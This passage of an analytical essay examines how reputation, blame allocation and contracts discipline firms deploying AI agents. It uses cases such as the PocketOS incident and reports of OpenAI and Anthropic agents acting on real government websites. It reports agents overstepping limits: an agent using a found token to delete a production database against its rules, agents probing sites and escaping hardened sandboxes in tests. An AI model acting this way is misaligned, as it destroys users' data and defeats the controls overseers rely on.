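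Other customers forget, or at least stop thinking about what happened. Facebook users who turned out not to be victims felt 11 per cent less violated after about two weeks, probably because the scandal was no longer on their minds. Molitor also suggests that the hospitality company recovered because customers give privacy limited attention.

New customers may never have heard of the incident. If a shop replaces a random quarter of its customers each year, only 42 per cent of its customers three years after an incident were there when it happened. Rivals have incidents too, so a shopper who left because of a leak has little reason to stay away once the new shop has also leaked addresses. The break-ins of 2026 left AI vendors' clients in much the same position.

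### Adding up a loss that fades

Suppose the shoe retailer loses 10 per cent of its customers because of an incident, and half of those still missing come back each quarter. It loses 10 per cent of its sales in the first quarter, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third and so on. The losses add up to 20 per cent of one quarter's sales, or 5 per cent of a year's.

If the retailer normally sells $500m of shoes a quarter and loses 30 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, the incident costs it $30m. This is the value of *R* in the original example, where the retailer decided against a $0.4m safety check. If the customers never came back, the same 10 per cent loss of sales would cost about $615m at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent a quarter, and the check would easily pay for itself.

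The retailer would have bought the check if *R* had been about $67m. To reach that figure, the number of missing customers would have to halve every eight months instead of every three. Doubling the initial loss to 20 per cent would raise *R* only to $60m. How long customers stay away can therefore matter as much as how many leave, and a researcher who measures only the first month after an incident could badly misjudge the penalty.

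### Good reputations wear away too

Economic theory predicts that good reputations also fade. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a firm whose buyers can't see how much care it takes. They see only the results, which depend partly on luck. The firm takes care only when that is profitable, but buyers think it may be the kind that always takes care, whatever the cost.

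At first, the firm may do best to imitate a careful one. But once buyers are almost sure it is careful, they will blame an incident on bad luck. The firm then loses little trust by skipping a precaution, so it begins to do so occasionally. Its record gradually becomes worse than a careful firm's, until buyers realize it isn't careful. Cripps and colleagues proved that the false reputation must eventually disappear if a trusted firm can gain in the short run by skipping precautions.

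Buyers can take a very long time to learn which firms are careless. Suppose a careful firm has a 3 per cent chance of an incident each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. A buyer who starts out thinking a firm equally likely to be either would need, on average, about 400 years of a careless firm's records to put the odds that it is careless at ten to one. If those percentages were instead the shares of refunds that each firm's agent gets wrong, the buyer would need records of only about 400 refunds. A vendor could therefore keep an undeserved reputation for preventing rare disasters for as long as it is in business, though it would soon lose one for handling refunds well.

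Some forgetting may even help discipline firms. In the model, the firm loses its incentive to prove itself as buyers become certain about what kind of firm it is. New managers or new customers bring back some doubt, which restores the incentive.

### When memory is long

Some firms seem to suffer lasting losses. Akey and colleagues found that breached firms had lower market valuations for up to five years. The business site TriplePundit blames lost trust for an almost 50 per cent fall in Target's profit in the quarter of its breach. But Target was also struggling with an expansion into Canada, and without a similar retailer for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from customers leaving over the breach.

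Frightened customers may stay away longer than angry ones. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes a survey of 208 US consumers about a breach at a website they often used. Angry customers tended to complain on social media and then return, while fearful ones were more likely to stop using the site. A rude chatbot mostly makes people angry, but an agent with access to their bank accounts could frighten them. Studies of ordinary breaches may therefore understate how many customers a firm deploying such an agent would lose for good.

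Studies of existing customers also overlook people who might have become customers. In a small experiment, Schlackl and Pethig gave 61 of 95 US adults an invented news item about a breach at a mobile-phone company. Those who read about their own provider were no more inclined to switch than people who read nothing. Those who read about a company they didn't use rated it much lower, though they may have disliked it beforehand.

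Business clients have better reasons to remember an incident than shoppers do. A retailer that rents a refund agent may have an incident report on file, letters from its lawyers and a contract with a fixed renewal date. Large buyers can ask bidders about past failures, and US government agencies keep written assessments of their contractors' work to consult when awarding new contracts. An incident can therefore count against a vendor long after it has left the news. If the client has signed for three years, the vendor may not lose the business until the contract ends, so the loss would not appear in its sales in the months after the incident.

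A client that remembers an incident may still stay. Suppose changing vendors costs a retailer $60,000 and lowers its yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 5 to 3 per cent. The change saves $10,000 a year on average, so it takes six years to pay for itself. But the client can use the incident to bargain for a lower price at renewal, which also costs the vendor money.

Memory matters most when a vendor fails repeatedly. With the same 3 and 5 per cent chances, a client who starts undecided should put the chance that the vendor is careless at 63 per cent after one incident and 82 per cent after three. A client who has forgotten the first two will put it at only 63 per cent. These figures ignore the years without incidents.

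## Whether the blame reaches the deployer

A customer who remembers an incident still has to decide whose fault it was. The shoe retailer's refund agent might use one company's model inside another company's software, run on a third company's servers, and follow the retailer's own instructions. In the original example, the retailer took 60 per cent of the blame for a known incident. If it could reduce its share to 20 per cent, the safety check would save it $0.06m a year instead of $0.18m, and it would have even less reason to pay for it.

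### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It then found an API token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else PocketOS kept with Railway, its cloud host. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command, which deleted the live data and the backups stored beside it within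 nine seconds. The newest other backup Crane could find was three months old.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the sequence of events. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person made them on its website, but carried them out at once when software sent the command. But Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that Crane could have chosen, but admits that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Even a narrower token that could change PocketOS's live web addresses might still have been able to delete its live data, because most of Railway's limits cover which projects a token can reach.

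| Firm | Role | Part in the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model vendor | Supplied the model that produced the command |
| Cursor | Maker of the agent | Connected the model to its tools and advertised guardrails, which didn't stop the command |
| Railway | Cloud host | Issued a token with full access and let one command delete live data immediately |
| PocketOS | Deployer | Left the token where the agent could read it and kept no recent backup elsewhere |

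Any one of the four could probably have prevented the deletion or made it much less serious, so each could reasonably blame the other three.

### Whom people blamed

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. PocketOS had paid for the best model available and written safety rules for the agent. Crane argued that this was exactly what vendors tell their clients to do. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" in a statement to ABC News, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

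Most early press coverage followed Crane's account. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* names the model and the tool but not the deployer, PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, however, criticised PocketOS for letting the agent work on live systems, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributed the deletion partly to the same decision. The blog post *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026) held Crane accountable as well as all three suppliers.

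Two reporters attributed Cursor to the wrong company. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib described it as Railway's product. If journalists covering the story can't tell which firm made which product, shoppers are unlikely to do better, and some of the blame will fall on firms that couldn't have prevented the fault.

The agent also attracted blame, because Crane had asked it to explain its actions and published its reply, which listed the rules it had broken. Such a reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its output whether or not the explanation is correct.

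PocketOS probably got off lightly because Crane told the story first, as a victim, in an account viewed 6.8 million times within days. Deployers fare worse when their customers tell the story. In 2025, for example, Cursor's own customer-support bot gave users a false answer. Fortune reported that critics blamed Cursor, partly for letting users think the bot was a person named Sam, and that the company apologised.

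Cursor's business survived all of this. SpaceX completed its $60bn purchase of the company behind Cursor in August 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI-Cursor clash widens as Altman-Musk feud heats up* (2026). The price doesn't show whether Cursor lost any clients because of the PocketOS incident, or whether the company would have sold for more without it.

### Going easier on machines

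*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports experiments on how people assign blame when the only detail that changes is whether a person or an algorithm made the mistake. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about a fictional investment company. Some learned that an error had lost its customers money, and then rated the company.

| Average rating of the company | Algorithm | Human |
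|---|---|---|
| No error | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| Error | 4.55 | 3.63 |

A human error lowered the rating by 1.68 points, and an algorithm's error lowered it by 1.00. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi attribute the difference to people seeing less of a mind in an algorithm and therefore holding it less responsible, which benefits the company.

In a second experiment, 157 people read that an invented electronics retailer had run a Covid charity appeal with an offensive headline. They were told that either its managers or its algorithms had designed the advertisement, and could then donate up to 150 cents of their own pay to the World Health Organization through the retailer. Those told that algorithms had designed it gave an average of 20.7 cents, compared with 7.8 cents from those told that managers had. The difference is statistically significant, but a charity donation is an indirect measure of whether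 somebody would shop at the retailer again.

Suppose the shoe retailer's penalty is $30m when a clerk makes the mistake. If the penalty for an agent's mistake were three-fifths of that, or $18m, the safety check would save the retailer $0.11m a year instead of $0.18m.

The retailer may not get this leniency, though. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people were less forgiving when an algorithm had human features such as a name, when it learned from data, when its task called for subjective judgement, and when it interacted with customers. A refund agent named Sam that chats with shoppers and judges whether their claims are honest meets all four conditions. The experiments also date from before most people had used a chatbot, and people may see more of a mind in an agent that can argue with them.

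Consumers also reacted less negatively when they knew that other technology was supervising the algorithm, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021). In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises firms to publicise technological supervision but says it may be wiser not to mention human supervision. The retailer's precaution is a person who checks large refunds. That check may prevent incidents, but telling customers about it could make them angrier if one still happens.

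Discrimination provokes more anger than a clumsy advertisement, but people are still less outraged when an algorithm is responsible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues) reports eight studies. In the second, 770 people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a recruiter or an algorithm had rated them poorly. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the recruiter and 61 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. People also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced.

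The gap was not statistically significant among the first 240 people, so Bigman and colleagues recruited more. Adding participants after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely, but the final gap is nearly six times its standard error, far too large for the extra recruitment to explain.

People were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, and they gave the company less credit when an algorithm, rather than its employees, had reduced inequality. A retailer may therefore gain less from an agent that treats customers unusually fairly than from clerks who do, which weakens the reward for care as well as the punishment for carelessness.

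In these experiments the algorithm belonged to the company that used it. The results show how much blame decreases when a machine replaces an employee, but not how people would divide the remaining blame between a deployer and its vendor.

### The nearest human

Blame can also move from a firm to one of its workers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone in a 2019 article of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human operator with little real control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the firm behind it.

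In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had a basis, because the driver had been watching a video at the time. But Uber had designed the job, which was to watch a car drive itself for hours and react within seconds if it went wrong.

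A retailer could easily, by accident, create a job in which a clerk takes the blame for its AI agent's mistakes. If the agent sends the clerk 400 refunds an hour to approve, the clerk has nine seconds for each. When a fraudulent one gets through, the clerk will be on record as having approved it. The retailer can then dismiss the clerk, announce that it has dealt with the problem and keep the same agent.

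### When one supplier fails everyone

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its clients a faulty software update that crashed their computers. It issued a fix 78 minutes later, but the damage had already spread around the world. Airlines cancelled about 3,000 US flights and delayed 11,400 more, and passengers slept on airport floors. A supplier's mistake had harmed its clients' customers, as could happen with an AI agent, although this was not an AI failure.

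Investors punished airlines after the CrowdStrike outage. Costa (2025), in *The Impact of the CrowdStrike Incident in the Stock Market*, found significant negative abnormal returns for listed airlines over the days around the outage. Most of CrowdStrike's clients were outside Asia, and airlines there lost more than Asian airlines. Losses did not differ between budget and full-service airlines.

This result comes from a single event, as does the fall in aviation shares after the Alaska Airlines door-plug accident. The regional pattern makes general bad news for airlines a less likely explanation, because such news would not obviously have left Asia unaffected.

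The fall doesn't have to reflect blame, either. Costa puts the cost to airlines at $500m, but Delta alone claimed to have lost about that much. Delta's market value was a little under $30bn, so its direct costs could justify a fall of about 1.7 per cent even if every passenger had blamed CrowdStrike.

Investors punished the supplier much harder. CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11 per cent that day, a loss of roughly $9bn, and by more than a third within about two weeks. But the company reported that it had kept 97 per cent of its subscription revenue from existing clients, partly by offering them extra products. Its shares had recovered by early 2025.

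Passengers may not care much where a fault began. Costa cites a study by Anderson and colleagues (2009), who found that airline customers' satisfaction fell sharply when the airline's internal problems caused delays, and that friendly staff did little to restore it. Passengers probably see a crashed check-in computer as an internal problem. Delta also took days longer to recover than its main rivals, so passengers had good reason to blame Delta for the later cancellations, even if they blamed CrowdStrike for the original outage.

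The hackers behind Target's 2013 data breach got in with login details stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, but the contractor received little attention. Few of Target's shoppers would have recognised its name, and they couldn't have taken their custom away from it. Target bore the losses, and its chief executive left within months. One breach can't show how shoppers usually divide the blame, but this one is consistent with how the Cursor bot's users reacted.

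An agent's failure will often look more like Target's breach than the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's clients lost their systems on the same morning, which made the common cause obvious. If a vendor's refund agent fails at one shop in March and at another in June, and each shop had given it different instructions, shoppers will blame the shops rather than the vendor.

### Blaming the chatbot in court

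A deployer may still have to pay even if it persuades the public to blame its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's rules did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay him the discount.

Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, so the passenger never had to find out who had built the chatbot. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, including interest and fees. Its decision does not bind other courts, and a sum that small would not change an airline's behaviour.

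Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has rejected the same excuse. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he was asked about OpenAI's agents, which had hacked an Australian government website. According to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), Ferguson promised to resist "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and rejected the idea that they break loose with desires of their own. He compared them to a hammer and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences.

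Ferguson added that when AI companies claim an agent escaped their control, the records show that somebody instructed it to do what it did. PocketOS is a counterexample, because Crane's rules forbade destructive actions and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access it had. The hammer comparison also doesn't settle who was holding the hammer, which could be the firm that ran the agent, the firm that built it or the employee who typed the request.

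Ferguson's record suggests that he would not automatically blame the vendor. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson thought a firm should be liable for a product with lawful uses only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a client would misuse it. On that reasoning, a retailer would be liable for its badly configured agent, but the vendor might not be.

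His remarks in Austin are not law, as Brinsa notes, but the FTC has acted since. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He also reports that the law professor Paul Ohm testified that US hacking laws fit agents badly, because they require a person to have intended the break-in.

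Zweifel-Keegan expects firms to need detailed logs of who authorised an agent's task and what limits applied. If these logs were published, they would help the public as well as the FTC. People could see who had chosen the token and who had ignored a warning, and could blame the careless firm rather than the one that handled its publicity worst.

### What the contract says

Vendors and deployers usually agree in advance on who pays if something goes wrong. A vendor's standard contract typically caps its liability to the client, often at the fees for the previous twelve months, and tends to exclude lost profits. An indemnity instead adds liability by committing one party to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other. Several AI vendors indemnify business clients against copyright claims over what their models produce, but vendors much less commonly cover an agent's bad decisions.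 The client often has to indemnify the vendor for claims that arise from how it used the product.

In the earlier example, the retailer might pay its vendor $104,000 a year and face direct costs of $11m after an incident. With a twelve-month cap, the vendor would pay less than 1 per cent of those costs. The retailer would bear the rest, which gives it a strong reason to choose its vendor carefully and watch the agent, even if shoppers blame somebody else.

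Liability caps can fail when the client proves serious misconduct. Delta sued CrowdStrike over the outage, and CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to less than $10m. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta go ahead with much of its case, including a claim of gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the cap. Caps also don't bind shoppers and bystanders, because they never signed the contract.

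### Would it be so bad if the vendor took the blame?

A vendor can sometimes fix a fault far more easily than its clients can. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway had extended its 48-hour delay, for every customer, to deletions made by software. It also recovered Crane's data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway was reconsidering how it issued tokens. Moving PocketOS's token to a safer place would have protected only PocketOS.

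The vendor may also have more to lose. The vendor with 500 clients, for example, loses $40,000 in future premiums for each client that leaves. Suppose 5 per cent of its clients would leave after a known incident if they blamed it entirely on the vendor, at a cost of $1m. A refund limit built into the agent lowers each client's yearly chance of an incident by two percentage points, which prevents ten incidents a year across all clients. If half of those would have become known and the vendor would have taken 40 per cent of the blame, the limit saves it $2m a year (10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $1m).

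The vendor would therefore pay up to $2m a year for a safeguard. Installing their own checks would cost its clients $0.4m each, or $200m in total, and none of them would do it for reputation alone. If the vendor took all the blame, it would pay up to $5m. Moving blame from deployers to the vendor could make everyone safer in this case.

The saving depends heavily on the vendor's size. A vendor with 50 clients would prevent a tenth as many incidents and have a tenth as many clients to lose, so the same safeguard would save it only $20,000 a year. Even the larger vendor's saving of $2m is tiny compared with the harm, which comes to $500m for ten incidents at $50m each. The vendor would therefore turn down many safeguards that society should want.

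The calculation also assumes that clients hear about one another's incidents, blame the right supplier and can switch to a safer one. Crane did not switch suppliers. After the data was restored, he praised Railway, worked with it on improvements and told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day.

Vendors cannot take every precaution for the deployer. Anthropic and Cursor could make an agent less likely to run a destructive command, and Railway could make the command reversible, but only PocketOS could limit which passwords it left in its files and keep a second copy of its data elsewhere. If its customers blame the vendors for everything, PocketOS has less reason to take those precautions.

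## Whether punished firms take more care

An incident usually both damages a firm's reputation and reveals risks the firm had missed, so a firm that takes more care afterwards may be responding to either. Within days of Jer Crane's post about the deleted database, Railway had changed its deletion rules for every customer. The publicity may have prompted the change, but Railway had also just learned that a single command could wipe out a client's data, and it might have done the same if Crane had complained in private.

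### After a breach or a recall

Firms do change after data breaches. Kamiya and colleagues found that attacked firms cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened their risk management. In *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, Banker and Feng (2019) found that executives in charge of computer systems were more likely to leave after breaches caused by faulty systems. But a firm can replace an executive without fixing its systems.

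Firms respond to breaches partly with public relations. Choi and Johnson (2019), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures*, linked breaches to a 64 per cent rise in hospitals' advertising spending over the following year. Akey and colleagues found that breached firms invested more in corporate social responsibility. Such spending may win back customers without making their data any safer.

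Security spending that follows a breach may also achieve less than spending that comes before one. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested after one. Early investment was also less effective when outside pressure prompted it. However, well-run organisations may invest earlier and suffer fewer breaches anyway.

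A firm that takes more care in one area can cause harm in another. *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) found that after a breach, hospitals took up to 2.7 minutes longer to give patients an electrocardiogram, and the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. New security steps may have slowed staff down.

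Repeat breaches are a poor measure of whether a firm has learned anything, because hackers keep returning to large firms with valuable data. A firm that cuts its yearly risk of a breach from 30 to 20 per cent after its first one still has about a two-in-three chance of another within five years.

Car recalls provide better evidence, because researchers can count later defects and injuries. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable.

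Luck could explain some of that improvement. A car maker that averages ten defects a year and has eighteen in one year will probably have fewer the next, even if it changes nothing. A large recall also takes faulty parts off the road, which prevents injuries even if the maker takes no more care over its next car. The gain in reliability suggests that makers learned something, but they could have learned it from the defects themselves or from the regulator.

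### Publishing the record

A law that makes a firm's record more visible without telling the firm anything new can separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning. In 2010 the US began requiring mine owners that file reports with the stock-market regulator to include their safety records, which were already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file.

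Injuries fell by 13 per cent and safety citations by 11 per cent relative to the other mines. Output per worker also fell, which is consistent with miners taking more time over safety. Owners could have under-reported injuries, but government inspectors issue the citations, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain the fall in both injuries and citations. The Upper Big Branch explosion is a more serious rival explanation. It killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine a few months before the law passed, and may have frightened other listed owners more than unlisted ones.

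Laws that require firms to tell people about data breaches seem to have had a smaller effect. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared US states that passed these laws in different years and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Firms may have protected data better to avoid having to notify people, but the reduction could also have happened without any extra care from firms, if people who were notified froze their credit before a thief used their details.

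The best-known study of public grading has not held up well. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

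*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the hospital result with more data. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades were introduced, so admissions were bound to fall afterwards. They fell by about as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Los Angeles restaurants did get higher scores, but inspectors may have become more generous once a restaurant could lose its A over a single point.

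In 2017 researchers tested how often three companies' face-analysis software misjudged a person's sex and published the results, naming the companies. Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
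| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, and two of them ended up far ahead of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. But nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The named companies also learned from the audit exactly where their software failed, which would have helped even if they had received the results in private. And because the second audit used the same photographs, it can't show how much the software improved at anything else.

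Public scores can lead firms to improve their scores without taking more care. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart-bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that surgery then shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients did worse. Similarly, a shop graded on how many honest refund claims its AI agent rejects could have the agent send every difficult claim to human staff, whose decisions aren't graded. Written warnings can also become less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about cyber risk became a weaker guide to later breaches after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include them regardless of their exposure.

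Other firms hide the next incident. Uber was already under investigation over one data breach when hackers took the details of 57 million passengers and drivers in 2016. It paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet, and the public found out a year later. The earlier investigation had given Uber more reason to conceal a second breach as well as to prevent one.

### What firms do after AI incidents

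Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to sort the responses reported for 6,893 entries in three AI incident databases. They started from an MIT list of ways to reduce AI risk, found that it left out much of what happens after a failure, and added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial.

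DPD's decision to switch off its swearing chatbot would count as a restriction, while Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions looks more like avoidance. The added categories account for about 40 per cent of all responses. That figure includes lawsuits and regulators' orders as well as firms' own actions, so it doesn't show how often firms try to avoid responsibility.

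Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial protects the firm's reputation while delaying the information that courts, regulators and the public need to reduce the harm. In the condition for discipline, a successful denial lowers attribution, so it saves the firm money without changing the agent.

The data can't show whether firms became safer, because each entry relies on a single media article, with no check on whether the firm did what it had announced. A retailer that promised to review its refund agent and never did would look the same in the data as one that fixed the agent.

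### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training its newest models twice in three months. The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

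Some of the changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI required stronger isolation for software that runs code written by a model, and disconnected more of its research systems from the internet. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring is a large expense that customers never see, adding roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

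OpenAI began its second pause in training on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

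OpenAI announced on 23 October, four weeks later, that training had resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access for training its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs inside them. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to search so hard for its own mistakes.

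The timing suggests that publicity mattered. The incidents dated from the summer, but OpenAI paused on the day it disclosed them. If its staff had known about them for weeks, concern about safety wouldn't explain why the company waited. But if they had only just understood what the agents had done, that discovery could have led to both the disclosure and the pause.

Regulatory pressure is a less likely cause. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI had warned the agencies involved, but President Trump said that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Concern about another escape is the most likely reason for the lasting changes, and publicity probably made OpenAI act sooner. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because a worse escape would also have been a disaster for OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI had also attributed the first pause partly to early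 evidence that its next model, Astra, could be dangerously good at hacking.

OpenAI was less open about another incident. TechRadar reported that it took weeks to disclose that one of its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised to change its approach.

### Anthropic goes offline

Anthropic made a narrower change in October. On the 9th it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations of its models. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

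The suspension directly addresses some of what went wrong. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice versions of the site failed to load. An agent without internet access couldn't have sent them. But customers will use Claude on real websites, and tests on imitation sites may miss faults that appear only on real ones.

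IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says that Anthropic's disclosure prompted the White House to tell AI companies to secure their systems, so that directive can't have prompted the disclosure. Anthropic may still have expected the directive, since it briefed the White House on the cases and the president had created a task force on AI five days before the report came out.

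Reputation doesn't explain the disclosure very well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases as having minimal real-world impact, and the public might never have heard of most of them. But Anthropic was about to go public, and investors can sue a company that leaves serious problems out of its prospectus. This gave it an unusually good reason to reveal the cases first and show that it was dealing with them.

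Anthropic had also begun to commit substantial resources to safety before any of its break-ins became public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes, however, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development.

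This effort failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where the July break-ins happened. Anthropic found the break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led it to check its own records. Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests on unreleased models and added real-time monitoring. OpenAI's bad publicity had led Anthropic to look for the same fault before Anthropic suffered any penalty of its own.

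Staff pressure may also have contributed, since many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders had signed a letter asking for the industry to coordinate on slowing down. But given the April work, the most likely cause of the October suspension is concern about safety, followed by the prospect of government action. Fear of a future scandal could also have motivated the April work, and that would count as discipline.

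Neither company's changes would make the shoe retailer's refund agent safer. They apply to training and testing, while the retailer decides how large a refund the agent can issue and who checks it.

### A study that could settle it

A better test would follow ordinary deployers from before their first incident. Researchers could recruit several hundred shops that use refund agents and match them by size, vendor and the agent's tasks. Some would have incidents that made the news, others would have similar incidents that hardly anyone heard about, and the rest would have none.

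To measure the effect of publicity, researchers would need incidents whose press coverage didn't depend on how bad they were or how careless the firm had been. Busy news days could provide them. If a firm's agent leaks addresses on the day of an election, newspapers may ignore a story they would have run a week later. Researchers could compare that firm with one whose similar leak was reported. Both had the same opportunity to learn from the mistake, so a difference in how much care they took afterwards would show the effect of publicity.

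Every few months, testers would send each agent the same set of honest and fraudulent claims without telling the shop. The numbers below are invented to show what they might find.

| Shops | Honest claims rejected before the incident | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Widely reported incident | 5% | 3% |
| Incident with little coverage | 5% | 4% |
| No incident | 5% | 5% |

In this example, the shops cut their error rate by one percentage point because of what they learned from the incident, and by another because of the publicity. The testers would need about 5,300 honest claims per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 3 and 4 per cent, and more if shops using the same vendor tend to make the same mistakes.

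Test claims wouldn't reveal rare disasters, so the researchers would also need to record what each agent is allowed to do and how closely people watch it. They could check the largest refund it can pay without approval, the files and passwords it can reach, and how many of its decisions a person reviews. Shops might not volunteer this information, but an insurer could require it as a condition of cover. The insurer's claims records would also include incidents the press never reported.
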